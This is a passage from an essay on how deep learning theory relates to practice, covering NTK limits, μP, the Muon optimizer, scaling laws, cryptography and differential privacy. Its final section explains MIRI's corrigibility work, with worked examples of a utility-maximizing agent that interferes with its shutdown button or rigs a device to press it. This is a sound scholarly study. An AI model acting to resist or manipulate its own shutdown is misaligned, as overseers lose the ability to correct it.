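where $\kappa$ is the number that makes the $L_j$ add up to $n$. $L_j$ is the share of pattern $j$ that the model learns. The examples provide a fixed budget of $n$, and patterns with large eigenvalues take most of it. If $p > n$ patterns have equal eigenvalues and the rest have none, this reduces to the formula of Hastie and colleagues for models past the double descent peak. As Simon and colleagues note, formulas of this kind accurately predict the test error of linearized networks on realistic data. That is a real success, because classical bounds only gave upper limits.

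In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested the theory's predictions of how networks change during training. They trained 100 networks with 8,192 units per layer on 128 examples, and the mean and spread of the outputs closely followed the formulas. They also trained a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, alongside its linearized version. The two had similar outputs and accuracy throughout training. They concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be operating in this regime, but acknowledged that some layers of modern networks might be far from it. Their experiments used learning rates small enough for the theory to apply.

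### Tests of accuracy on images

Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the exact kernel for convolutional networks, which are designed for images. They tested the kernel for an 11-layer network with global average pooling, which averages features over all positions in the image. It classified 77.43 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about ten percentage points better than any earlier method with a fixed kernel. The matching finite network, trained without extras such as weight decay, got 82.92 percent.

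They summarized the gap as 5 to 6 points, but it varied a lot. Among networks without pooling, the kernel was 4.5 points ahead at three layers and 11.5 points behind at 21.

Larger comparisons became possible with software such as *Neural Tangents* (2019), which lets a user define a finite network and its infinite counterpart in the same few lines of code. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared three architectures on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in percent for networks scaled as in the theory.

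| Architecture | Finite, plain training | Finite, with large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping | Infinite (NTK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 77.5 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.6 | 82.4 | 77.0 |

The infinite network outperforms the finite one outright only when the architecture is fully connected, which few people would choose for images. In the convolutional network without pooling, the finite version does better once it is trained with ordinary techniques. Large learning rates and weight decay both break the correspondence between finite networks and the kernel, so these techniques may help partly because they take the network out of the regime the theory describes.

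The Gaussian-process kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, usually did slightly better than the NTK. This suggests that training the lower layers adds little when their features can't change. Still, better image preprocessing raised the NTK with pooling to 83.2 percent accuracy, within two points of finite networks given the same preprocessing. From these numbers alone, one could reasonably have concluded that the kernel captured most of what mattered.

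### More data and more width

Comparing the accuracy of two methods at a single dataset size doesn't show how fast each improves with more data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore measured how quickly test error falls with the number of training examples $m$. The task was to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images.

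Vyas and colleagues measured how test error falls with the number of training examples, $m$. The error fell roughly as $m^{-0.307}$ for a convolutional network, $m^{-0.213}$ for its infinite-width kernel, and $m^{-0.185}$ for the finite network's own kernel at initialization. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network and 26 times as much for the infinite-width kernel. The network kept its advantage when they changed the learning rate within a practical range, turned off momentum or trained without early stopping.

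They also varied the width while keeping the number of examples fixed. As the width grew, the finite network's kernel kept improving toward the infinite one. In this setting, the network itself improved at first, then got worse as it became very wide and approached the limit that the theory describes, with its error rising toward the kernel's. The proofs of equivalence need the width to be much larger than the number of training examples, but nearly all practical networks are trained on far more examples than they have units in a layer.

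In a further experiment, Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, computed each network's kernel after training, and used it to fit the same 500 images. The more images a network had been trained on, the better its kernel did. So training had changed the kernel in useful ways, and the fixed kernel lacked these changes.

### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the kernel behavior comes from the scale of the model's output and has little to do with the number of parameters. For almost any model whose initial output is zero, multiplying the output by a large number $\alpha$ means the weights need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to fit the data, and over such a short distance the model is nearly linear. They called this lazy training. In the infinite-width theory, the factor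 $1/\sqrt n$ has the same effect, because the output can change by much more than any single weight does.

They then made standard image networks lazy on purpose. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 got 89.7 percent of test images right with normal training and 61.7 percent in the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0 and 56.7 percent. These gaps exaggerate the effect of losing feature learning, because the lazy networks mostly failed to fit the data, getting only 61.0 and 55.0 percent of their training images right. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues had similar trouble training linearized networks with pooling, which were still below 90 percent training accuracy after more than 10 million steps. The exact kernel avoids this problem, so the gaps Arora and colleagues found are a fairer measure.

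### Why some targets defeat a fixed kernel

Theory can also show where the advantage of feature learning comes from. Suppose the true label depends on a $d$-dimensional input only through a single hidden unit, $\phi(w_*\cdot x)$, and the inputs vary equally in every direction. A network can find the direction $w_*$ and ignore the rest. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, cite a result that a one-unit network learns such a target from about $d\log d$ examples. For $d=100$ that is about 460, ignoring constants.

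The kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it can't concentrate on $w_*$. With between roughly $d^k$ and $d^{k+1}$ examples, it learns only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree $k$ can express. In 100 dimensions, it needs about a million examples to learn the cubic part. For a typical $\phi$, a polynomial of any fixed degree leaves some error, and the kernel can't eliminate that error if the number of examples grows only as a fixed power of $d$.

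This seems to conflict with how well kernels do on CIFAR-10. Ghorbani and colleagues' explanation is that images vary most in the directions that determine their labels, namely the coarse, low-frequency parts of the picture. Suppose the label depends on $d_0$ of the $d$ input directions, and the inputs have $r^2$ times as much variance in those directions as in the others. The number of examples the kernel needs then depends on an effective dimension, the larger of $d_0$ and $d/r^2$. If five of 100 directions matter and have ten times the variance, the effective dimension falls from 100 to 10, and learning the cubic part takes around 1,000 examples.

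If the explanation is right, adding high-frequency noise to both the training and test images should hurt kernels much more than networks. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Kernels and a two-layer network started with similar accuracy, but the kernels' accuracy fell much faster as the noise increased.

### A limit in which features move

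Infinite width does not by itself rule out feature learning. Replace $1/\sqrt n$ in the one-layer network with $1/n$. Changing the output by one unit now requires each of the $n$ outgoing weights to move by about 1, which is as large as the weights themselves. The incoming weights also move substantially, so the hidden units come to compute new features and the kernel changes during training. (The learning rate has to be larger to make up for the smaller gradients.)

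Four groups worked out this limit in 2018. They treated each hidden unit as a particle, with its weights as the particle's position. The network's output is an average over the particles, so when there are infinitely many, only their distribution matters, and a deterministic equation describes how that distribution changes during training. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory. Chizat and Bach proved that an infinitely wide two-layer network trained this way can reach the lowest possible loss if its initial weights are varied enough, but they didn't establish how many units or how much time that takes.

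The two scalings also differ in practice. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks to imitate a teacher network with three hidden units in 100 dimensions. Test error was high for wide networks with $1/\sqrt n$ scaling but stayed fairly close to zero with $1/n$ scaling. In 2020 and 2021 other researchers extended the idea to deep networks, which led to the maximal update parameterization (μP), a rule for choosing learning rates and initial weights as networks get wider.

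The mean-field limit is much harder to solve. Its kernel depends on the data and on the whole course of training, so it has no general formula like $\mathbf k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y$. Theorists have exact results for special cases, such as Gaussian inputs with labels that depend on a few directions. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each solvable model covers only part of what nonlinear networks do, and that no unified framework has emerged. The forum post *Maybe I was too harsh* credits the mean-field tradition with predictions that held up in practice, but argues that it is still far from explaining why gradient descent generalizes or which features a network will learn.

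### Choosing a limit because it can be solved

Theorists had good reasons to start with the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling. It matches the usual rule for setting initial weights, which keeps signals from vanishing or exploding as they pass through the layers, and it leads to equations that can be solved exactly. But these reasons are unrelated to whether the limit preserves what makes deep networks useful.

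The theorems showed that the kernel picture was missing something, since a kernel fixed before training cannot adapt to the data. Chizat and colleagues raised this concern within six months of the original paper. But no theorem could determine how far practical networks were from the limit, or how much accuracy they would lose by reaching it. The early experiments were misleading on both points because they used wide networks, small learning rates and a single dataset size. The case against the kernel picture became strong only when researchers varied the scale of the output, the amount of data and the structure of the inputs.

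Under the scoring scheme, the theory explained after the fact why very wide networks can fit their training data, and it correctly predicted the learning curves of kernel methods. It misled people who took it as an explanation of how ordinary networks generalize.

### Where the kernel picture still holds

The linear approximation should work best when a network already has good features and needs only a small adjustment. This is often the case in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a new task. Simon and colleagues (2026) report recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models takes place close to the linearized regime, citing Sadhika Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland (2025). Malladi and colleagues tested the idea on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved like kernel regression when they phrased the task as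 filling in a missing word, much like the model's original training.

The kernel in this case is taken from the model after its original training, so it already contains learned features. Even so, Vyas and colleagues found that a kernel taken from a network trained on a fixed number of images improved more slowly with additional data than the network did. Their result concerns small image networks, but it suggests that the kernel approximation may be less reliable for long fine-tuning runs on large datasets.

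Data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction, also uses linearization. Retraining a large model without each example in turn would take far too much computation. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues published in 2023, instead treats the trained network as a linear model in its own gradients, compressed by random projection, and uses that model to estimate the effect of removing an example. The linear model around the final weights only has to be good enough to estimate the effect of small changes to the data, so the kernel need not have stayed constant during training.

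## Where theory has and has not changed engineering practice

Another way to judge learning theory is to trace where engineers' methods came from. In training large networks, one rule for setting learning rates and part of the idea behind a popular new optimizer came from theory. Most other standard methods came from trial and error, and theorists explained them later or are still trying to.

### Learning rates for wider networks

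The learning rate controls how far each training step moves a network's weights. If it is too low, the network learns slowly, and if it is too high, training fails. Engineers normally try several values, but they can rarely afford to train a very large model more than once. They would like to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one.

With the usual scaling, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network works badly on a much wider one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple networks on CIFAR-10 with 256 to 8,192 units per layer, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. When they used the maximal update parameterization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu had derived from the mean-field limit, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

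The rule follows from how much one training step changes each layer's output. A hidden unit adds up $n$ inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a weight. As in the kernel limit, the contributions of the random initial weights mostly cancel, while the changes from a training step add up. The weights should therefore start at a size of about $1/\sqrt n$ but move by only about $1/n$ per step. Adam, the most common optimizer, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so its learning rate for hidden layers should shrink like $1/n$.

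Similar reasoning gives the exponents for the other layers:

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Input (such as word embeddings) | fixed | fixed |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Output | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ |

The usual scaling initializes the output layer's weights with variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the network's width, and uses a single learning rate for every layer. With maximal update parametrization (μP), an engineer who widens a network from 256 to 4,096 units divides the learning rates of the hidden and output layers by 16 and leaves the input layer's unchanged. Transformers also need their attention scores rescaled.

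Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one input $x$, one output and $n$ linear hidden units. Its output is $(V\cdot U)\,x$, where $U$ lists the incoming weights, with variance 1, and $V$ the outgoing ones, with variance $1/n$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate 1 turns $V$ into $V+\theta U$ and $U$ into $U+\theta V$, where $\theta$ depends on the error but not on the width. The number multiplying $x$ becomes

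$$V\cdot U+\theta\,U\cdot U+\theta\,V\cdot V+\theta^2\,U\cdot V.$$

Because $U\cdot U$ is about $n$, a $\theta$ of 0.01 changes the output by about $x$ when there are 100 hidden units and by about $100x$ when there are 10,000. For plain gradient descent, μP divides the learning rate of $V$ by $n$, multiplies that of $U$ by $n$, and starts $V$ with variance $1/n^2$. The two middle terms are then about $\theta$ each, so the output changes by about $0.02x$ at any width. Dividing a single learning rate by $n$ would also keep the change in output from growing with width, but $U$ would then hardly change, and a very wide network would behave like a fixed kernel.

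Since a step has about the same effect at every width, the curve of loss against learning rate approaches a fixed shape as the network widens, and its lowest point stays at about the same learning rate. This is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the loss does, because otherwise there would be no reason to train the larger network. Experiments show that it does, but Yang and colleagues could not explain why. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and roughly determine the best settings.

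### Tests on BERT and GPT-3

Yang and colleagues then tuned real language models this way. To tune BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, they tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and it also provided settings for the smaller BERT-base. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. When they copied the settings without μP, training diverged.

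"Tensor Programs V" also tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters by searching on a model with 40 million, which took 7 percent as much compute as the full training run. The tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model had a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a model retrained with the original settings. The learning rate may not account for the whole gain, because the retrained model used a different form of attention by mistake and the μP model needed higher numerical precision to avoid diverging.

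Yang and colleagues did not expect the method to transfer settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, because these depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Other settings transferred to deeper networks, larger batches and longer training in many of their experiments, but they had no theory to explain why.

### Which laboratories use μP

*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) documents an early use of μP. Its developers ran 200 random trials on a 40-million-parameter model and used the best settings for models with 111 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several other openly documented language models that used variants of μP, including ones from Falcon and Cohere. It adds that configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that it used μP, and that the GPT-4 report cites a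 key μP paper, although a citation is weak evidence that OpenAI used the method.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a method called MetaP for setting each layer's learning rate and initial scale. Meta found that the settings transferred across width, depth, batch size and amount of training data, but did not explain how the method works. CompleteP, the method in *Don't be lazy* (2025), extends μP to cover depth as well as width. For models with 1.9 billion parameters, it used 11.8 percent less computation than μP when each model had its best shape, and 34.4 percent less when the models had 179 layers.

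### Right rule, wrong reason

The derivation of μP assumes that each weight update stays closely aligned with the layer's inputs. Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment in language models and found that the assumption holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, wide networks need updates as large relative to their weights as narrow networks do, but μP makes them too small.

Engineers had already found a remedy without knowing why it worked. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With AdamW, the usual combination of Adam and weight decay, the weights eventually reach a size at which shrinking and growth balance. The size of each update relative to the weights is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. If a network becomes 16 times as wide and μP divides $\eta$ by 16, the relative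 updates become a quarter as large. The remedy is to multiply $\lambda$ by 16, which restores the relative updates and makes learning rates transfer much better. For most of training, weight decay therefore cancels the scaling that μP prescribes. The scaling's remaining effect is to lower the learning rate for wide networks early on. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace this effect with a stronger warmup, in which the learning rate starts low and rises.

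*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four ways μP differs from the usual scaling for GPT-style models trained with AdamW. Nearly all the benefit came from giving the word embeddings a higher learning rate. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, the exponents that worked best in many settings were ones the theory would have excluded, which suggests that the theory is too conservative.

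Learning rates fitted to experiments have outperformed μP's in at least one large test. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at a range of learning rates and fitted a formula to the results. In their formula, the best rate falls by about 14 percent when the model doubles in size and by about 22 percent when the data doubles. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the models using the formula's learning rates scored higher on two knowledge benchmarks than those using μP. The μP models also relied on newer rules for longer training and for sparse models (which use only some of their parameters on each token), so the test doesn't isolate the effect of μP's width exponents. Zhou and colleagues saw no significant gain from giving embeddings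 their own learning rate, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result.

Developers still rely heavily on small experiments. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on open models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes using such experiments to choose learning rates across model sizes and to check whether the rates transfer as sparse models grow.

### Could engineers have found μP without the theory?

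*Quick Paper Review*, a forum post about the paper by Simon and colleagues, argues that one can derive μP by experiment or from a simple toy model. Its author had also heard from deep learning engineers that academic theories of this kind were not useful for language models. The linear network above supports the claim about toy models, since the calculation takes only a few lines.

Before μP, laboratories had for years widened networks using a scaling that made the best learning rate change with width. The calculation behind μP is easy once someone asks what should stay constant as width grows, and that question came from the study of infinite-width limits. The post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls μP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory. It traces the work to earlier research at Google Brain on how signals travel through untrained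 networks.

μP counts as having guided practice under the scoring scheme, even though its derivation explains only the beginning of training and engineers who can run enough small experiments may now do as well without it.

### Shampoo and Muon

An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights. In 2018, Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer used the theory of online convex optimization to design one called Shampoo, and proved a performance guarantee for convex problems. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$, Shampoo keeps running sums $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$, and moves the weights along $-L^{-1/4}GR^{-1/4}$.

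The gradient, like any matrix, can be written as $G=P\Sigma Q^\top$, where $P$ and $Q$ contain perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ contains the gradient's strength along each. If the sums in Shampoo's formula include only the current gradient, the formula simplifies to $-PQ^\top$, which keeps the directions but makes all the strengths equal. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates $PQ^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications, starting from an average of recent gradients. If the gradient is 100 times as strong along one direction as along another, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first, but Muon moves equally far along both.

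Jeremy Bernstein and colleagues gave a reason to use the update $-PQ^\top$. Among all updates with the same spectral norm, it reduces the loss fastest for small steps. The spectral norm limits how much an update can change a layer's output, which is close to what μP is designed to control. Muon became known through public contests to train small networks as fast as possible, where anyone could check an improvement with little compute.

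Large laboratories soon adopted Muon. According to the PyTorch deep learning project, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, and Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses Muon for most of the model because it converged faster and made training more stable, but keeps AdamW for the embeddings and a few other parts. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, Muon needs fewer steps than AdamW to reach a given loss, although each step takes more computation. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) still describes Adam as the dominant optimizer for language models, and the K2-Horizon developers used AdamW.

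Theory suggested the form of Muon's update, but whether it explains why Muon works is less clear. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) reports that random or inverted strengths work as well as equal ones. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026), which offers a formal separation between Muon and stochastic gradient descent, appeared only after laboratories had trained some of their largest models with Muon. PyTorch's version of Muon uses the step-size scaling from Jordan's implementation by default and offers Bernstein's theoretical scaling as an option.

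### Scaling laws came from measurement

Scaling laws have probably influenced the design of language models more than any theorem. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that test loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation used for training. They used their fits to recommend spending most extra computation on larger models, so that 100 times as much computation would train a model about 29 times as large on only about 3.5 times as much data.

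Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in 2022 after training more than 400 models. One of their methods fitted the formula

$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Computation is roughly proportional to $ND$. Minimizing the loss for a fixed amount of computation makes $N$ grow as the computation to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The fitted exponents were similar, 0.34 and 0.28, so the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 10 for 100 times the computation.

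Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using about as much computation as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text and scored 67.5 percent on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. Later analyses traced much of the disagreement with Kaplan's group to details such as how to count parameters and how to tune small models, and researchers corrected the error through more careful measurement, without help from theory.

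Joel Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that theoretical work typically predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1 for the effect of more data, but they measured 0.07 to 0.35 on real tasks. A later explanation assumes that the data vary in $d$ important dimensions. A model with $N$ parameters can divide that space into about $N$ pieces, each about $N^{-1/d}$ across. If the model is linear within each piece, its error is proportional to the square of that width, and its squared error to $N^{-4/d}$. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for language models would then imply about 53 dimensions. But Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance for realistic data and networks.

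Theory has been a little more productive on batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each update. Engineers popularized the rule of doubling the learning rate when the batch size doubles. Theorists justified the rule by treating training as a continuous process with random noise. In 2022 Malladi and colleagues extended that approach to optimizers like Adam and concluded that, for these optimizers, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

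### Adam and batch normalization

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 with a proof that it converges on convex problems. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides each step by the square root of that average. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed that the proof was wrong and gave a simple problem on which Adam ends up at the worst possible answer.

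In a version of their example, the gradient with respect to a single number $x$ repeats the cycle 3, −1, −1. These add up to 1, so an optimizer should gradually lower $x$. Suppose Adam's running average of squared gradients gives 90 percent of its weight to the newest one. If we ignore the smoothing that Adam also applies to the gradients themselves, the three steps are about −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97 times the learning rate. Adam shrinks the large gradient so much that the two small ones outweigh it, and $x$ rises.

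Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected version of Adam, called AMSGrad, with a valid convergence proof. Most engineers kept using Adam because it worked on their networks and AMSGrad offered no consistent advantage. Adam's usual settings give its running average a much longer memory than in Reddi's example of Adam failing to converge. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved that unmodified Adam can converge if the memory is long enough for the problem.

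Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. It rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples to a standard mean and variance. With it, an image classifier matched its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy believed it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift," the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers learn.

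In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalization speeds up training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. They added random noise after the normalization, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. This made the layers' inputs shift more than in a network without batch normalization, yet the noisy network trained faster than the unnormalized one and almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that batch normalization instead makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, and proved this in some settings. Engineers could use the method without waiting for an explanation because they could see from training curves that it worked.

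### Benchmarks and held-out tests

Moritz Hardt, a coauthor of the random-label experiments, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that shared datasets and held-out tests guided the field's progress more than theory did. Researchers could build models however they liked, as long as they compared them on the same test set. Simon and colleagues likewise credit much of the past decade's progress to researchers organizing around agreed benchmark tasks.

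Hardt's case includes a puzzle for theory. Hoeffding's inequality requires models to be fixed in advance, but researchers adjust their models after seeing published scores. With 10,000 test images, 1,000 rounds of such adjustment could in the worst case produce errors in the scores on the order of 30 percentage points, compared with about 2.3 for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

To check whether researchers had overfit the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images in 2019, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old tests came with even larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been overfitting the old tests, the later models should have gained less on the new images. The benchmarks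 therefore ranked models more reliably than the worst-case theory suggested.

Benchmarks have left engineers with little use for tighter generalization bounds. But benchmarks still rely on some theory, because the held-out test is an application of a simple theorem.

### Cryptography

In some fields of computer science, definitions and proofs came before engineering practice. In 1976, before any commercial system existed, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Later theorists defined security precisely and proved, for particular systems, that anyone who could break the system could also solve a specific mathematical problem.

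One important modern example resembles a learning problem, since the task is to learn a rule, given by a secret list of numbers $s$, from many noisy examples. Each published example contains a random list $a$ and the remainder when $a\cdot s$ plus a small error is divided by a fixed number $q$. Without the errors, finding $s$ would only require solving linear equations, but the usual method for doing so magnifies the errors until they hide the answer. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that an efficient method for solving random cases would give an efficient quantum method for the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

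Blum and Rivest's hardness theorem left open whether real training data resemble the worst case. Cryptographers avoid this problem because they can design a system to satisfy a security theorem's assumptions, by having the software draw keys and errors at random in the way the theorem requires. An engineer training an image classifier cannot control how photographs are distributed.

A cryptographic security proof still depends on the underlying problem being hard, which nobody has proved. Designers usually choose key sizes based on how much computation the best known attacks need, because the theorems are too loose to give practical numbers. Real devices can also leak information that the security definitions don't cover. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed how to recover secret keys by timing a computer's calculations. Public attempts to break proposed systems are therefore essential. In 2022 researchers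 broke SIKE, a candidate for a US standard, in about an hour on an ordinary processor.

Recent results tested the assumptions behind lattice cryptography. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found (*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, The Record, December 2026). Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices with extra structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than exponentially. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the group expects the attack to improve.

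If an attack breaks a problem that security proofs assume is hard, the proofs remain correct, but the systems that rely on them lose their guarantee. Engineers can use the proofs to identify those systems.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also began with a definition. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith asked that the published results of a data analysis should hardly depend on any one person's record. A randomized procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

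$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set of results $S$ and every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record. To publish a count privately, one can add random noise $z$ with probability density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$. One person can change the count by at most 1, and shifting the noise by 1 changes its density by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The proof needs no assumption about the data or about what an attacker already knows, because the builder supplies the randomness.

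The strength of differential privacy's guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent. The US Census Bureau used a total $\varepsilon$ of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, which allows the probability to change by a factor of about 330 million. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues found that Apple's system on Mac computers permitted a total $\varepsilon$ of up to 16 per day. Actual leaks may be far smaller than these limits, but at such values the theorem by itself guarantees almost nothing, like a vacuous generalization bound.

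Builders of differentially private systems choose large values of $\varepsilon$, which require less noise, because noise makes the results less accurate. In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, with $\varepsilon$ at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It performed about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) adapts μP, a method for reusing learning rates across model sizes, to differentially private training. In a small test on Shakespeare's text, the best learning rate was the same for models with 76 million and 788 million parameters.

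### What useful theory had in common

The theory that reached practice, including the earlier work behind boosting and support vector machines, tended to have four features:

- It concerned something engineers could set or measure. μP gives a learning rate for each layer, and differential privacy gives an amount of noise. Nobody's training code has a setting for the VC dimension of a network.
- People could test it cheaply. A few small networks are enough to see whether the best learning rate drifts with width. Cryptographers cannot test for security directly, but they can publish a system and invite others to break it.
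- Its assumptions held, or builders could make them hold. Cryptographic software draws its own random keys, and private systems add their own noise.
- It did better than tuning. μP spread because it saved expensive trials, and Zhou and colleagues' results weaken the case for it for the same reason. Generalization bounds had to compete with test sets, which are cheap and more accurate.

These cases are few, and knowing which theories succeeded makes it easy to find features that seem to explain their success. Different theories may also need different features to succeed. μP and Muon spread because engineers could see the benefit for themselves, even though the theories behind them only partly describe real training. In cryptography and privacy, a system that survives every known attack may still fail against the next one, so it matters much more that the theory's assumptions hold.

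## Alignment programs built on idealized agents

Cryptographers can prove a theorem first and then build a system that satisfies its assumptions. Some alignment researchers hoped to work in a similar order, and proved theorems about idealized agents before anyone had built the AI systems that worried them. The idealized agent usually maximizes expected utility, which means it gives every outcome a numerical score (using a utility function) and always takes the action with the highest average score.

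The most capable systems turned out to be language models, which developers train by adjusting billions of weights. Their code contains no utility function over outcomes, and nobody knows how to infer one from the weights.

### A shutdown button for a utility maximizer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made idealized agents its main subject in 2013 and called the program agent foundations. The program's best-known problem comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). *Corrigibility* calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and studies a small version of the problem in which the agent acts, its programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button. It should neither prevent nor cause the press, and any machines it builds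 should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

The obvious approach, giving shutdown a fixed score, can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth 4, and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent then expects 7. If it can give up 1 unit of work value to cut the chance of a press to 10 percent, it expects $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 4 = 8.5$, so it interferes. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed.

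Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method by Stuart Armstrong that makes the agent indifferent to the button. Write $U_N$ for the normal utility function and $U_S$ for one that rewards shutting down. If the programmers press the button after action $a$, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a].$$

Both cases are now worth $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a]$, so the agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But it also won't give up any to make its machines obey the button, and it can gain by pressing the button itself. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, heads is the only result that can occur without a press, so building the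 arm is worth 10.

Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* notes that their results follow directly from expected utility maximization, without unusual assumptions about agents. The results are therefore hard to dispute for agents that maximize expected utility, but the developer of a language model has no utility function $U_N$ to which a correction could be added.

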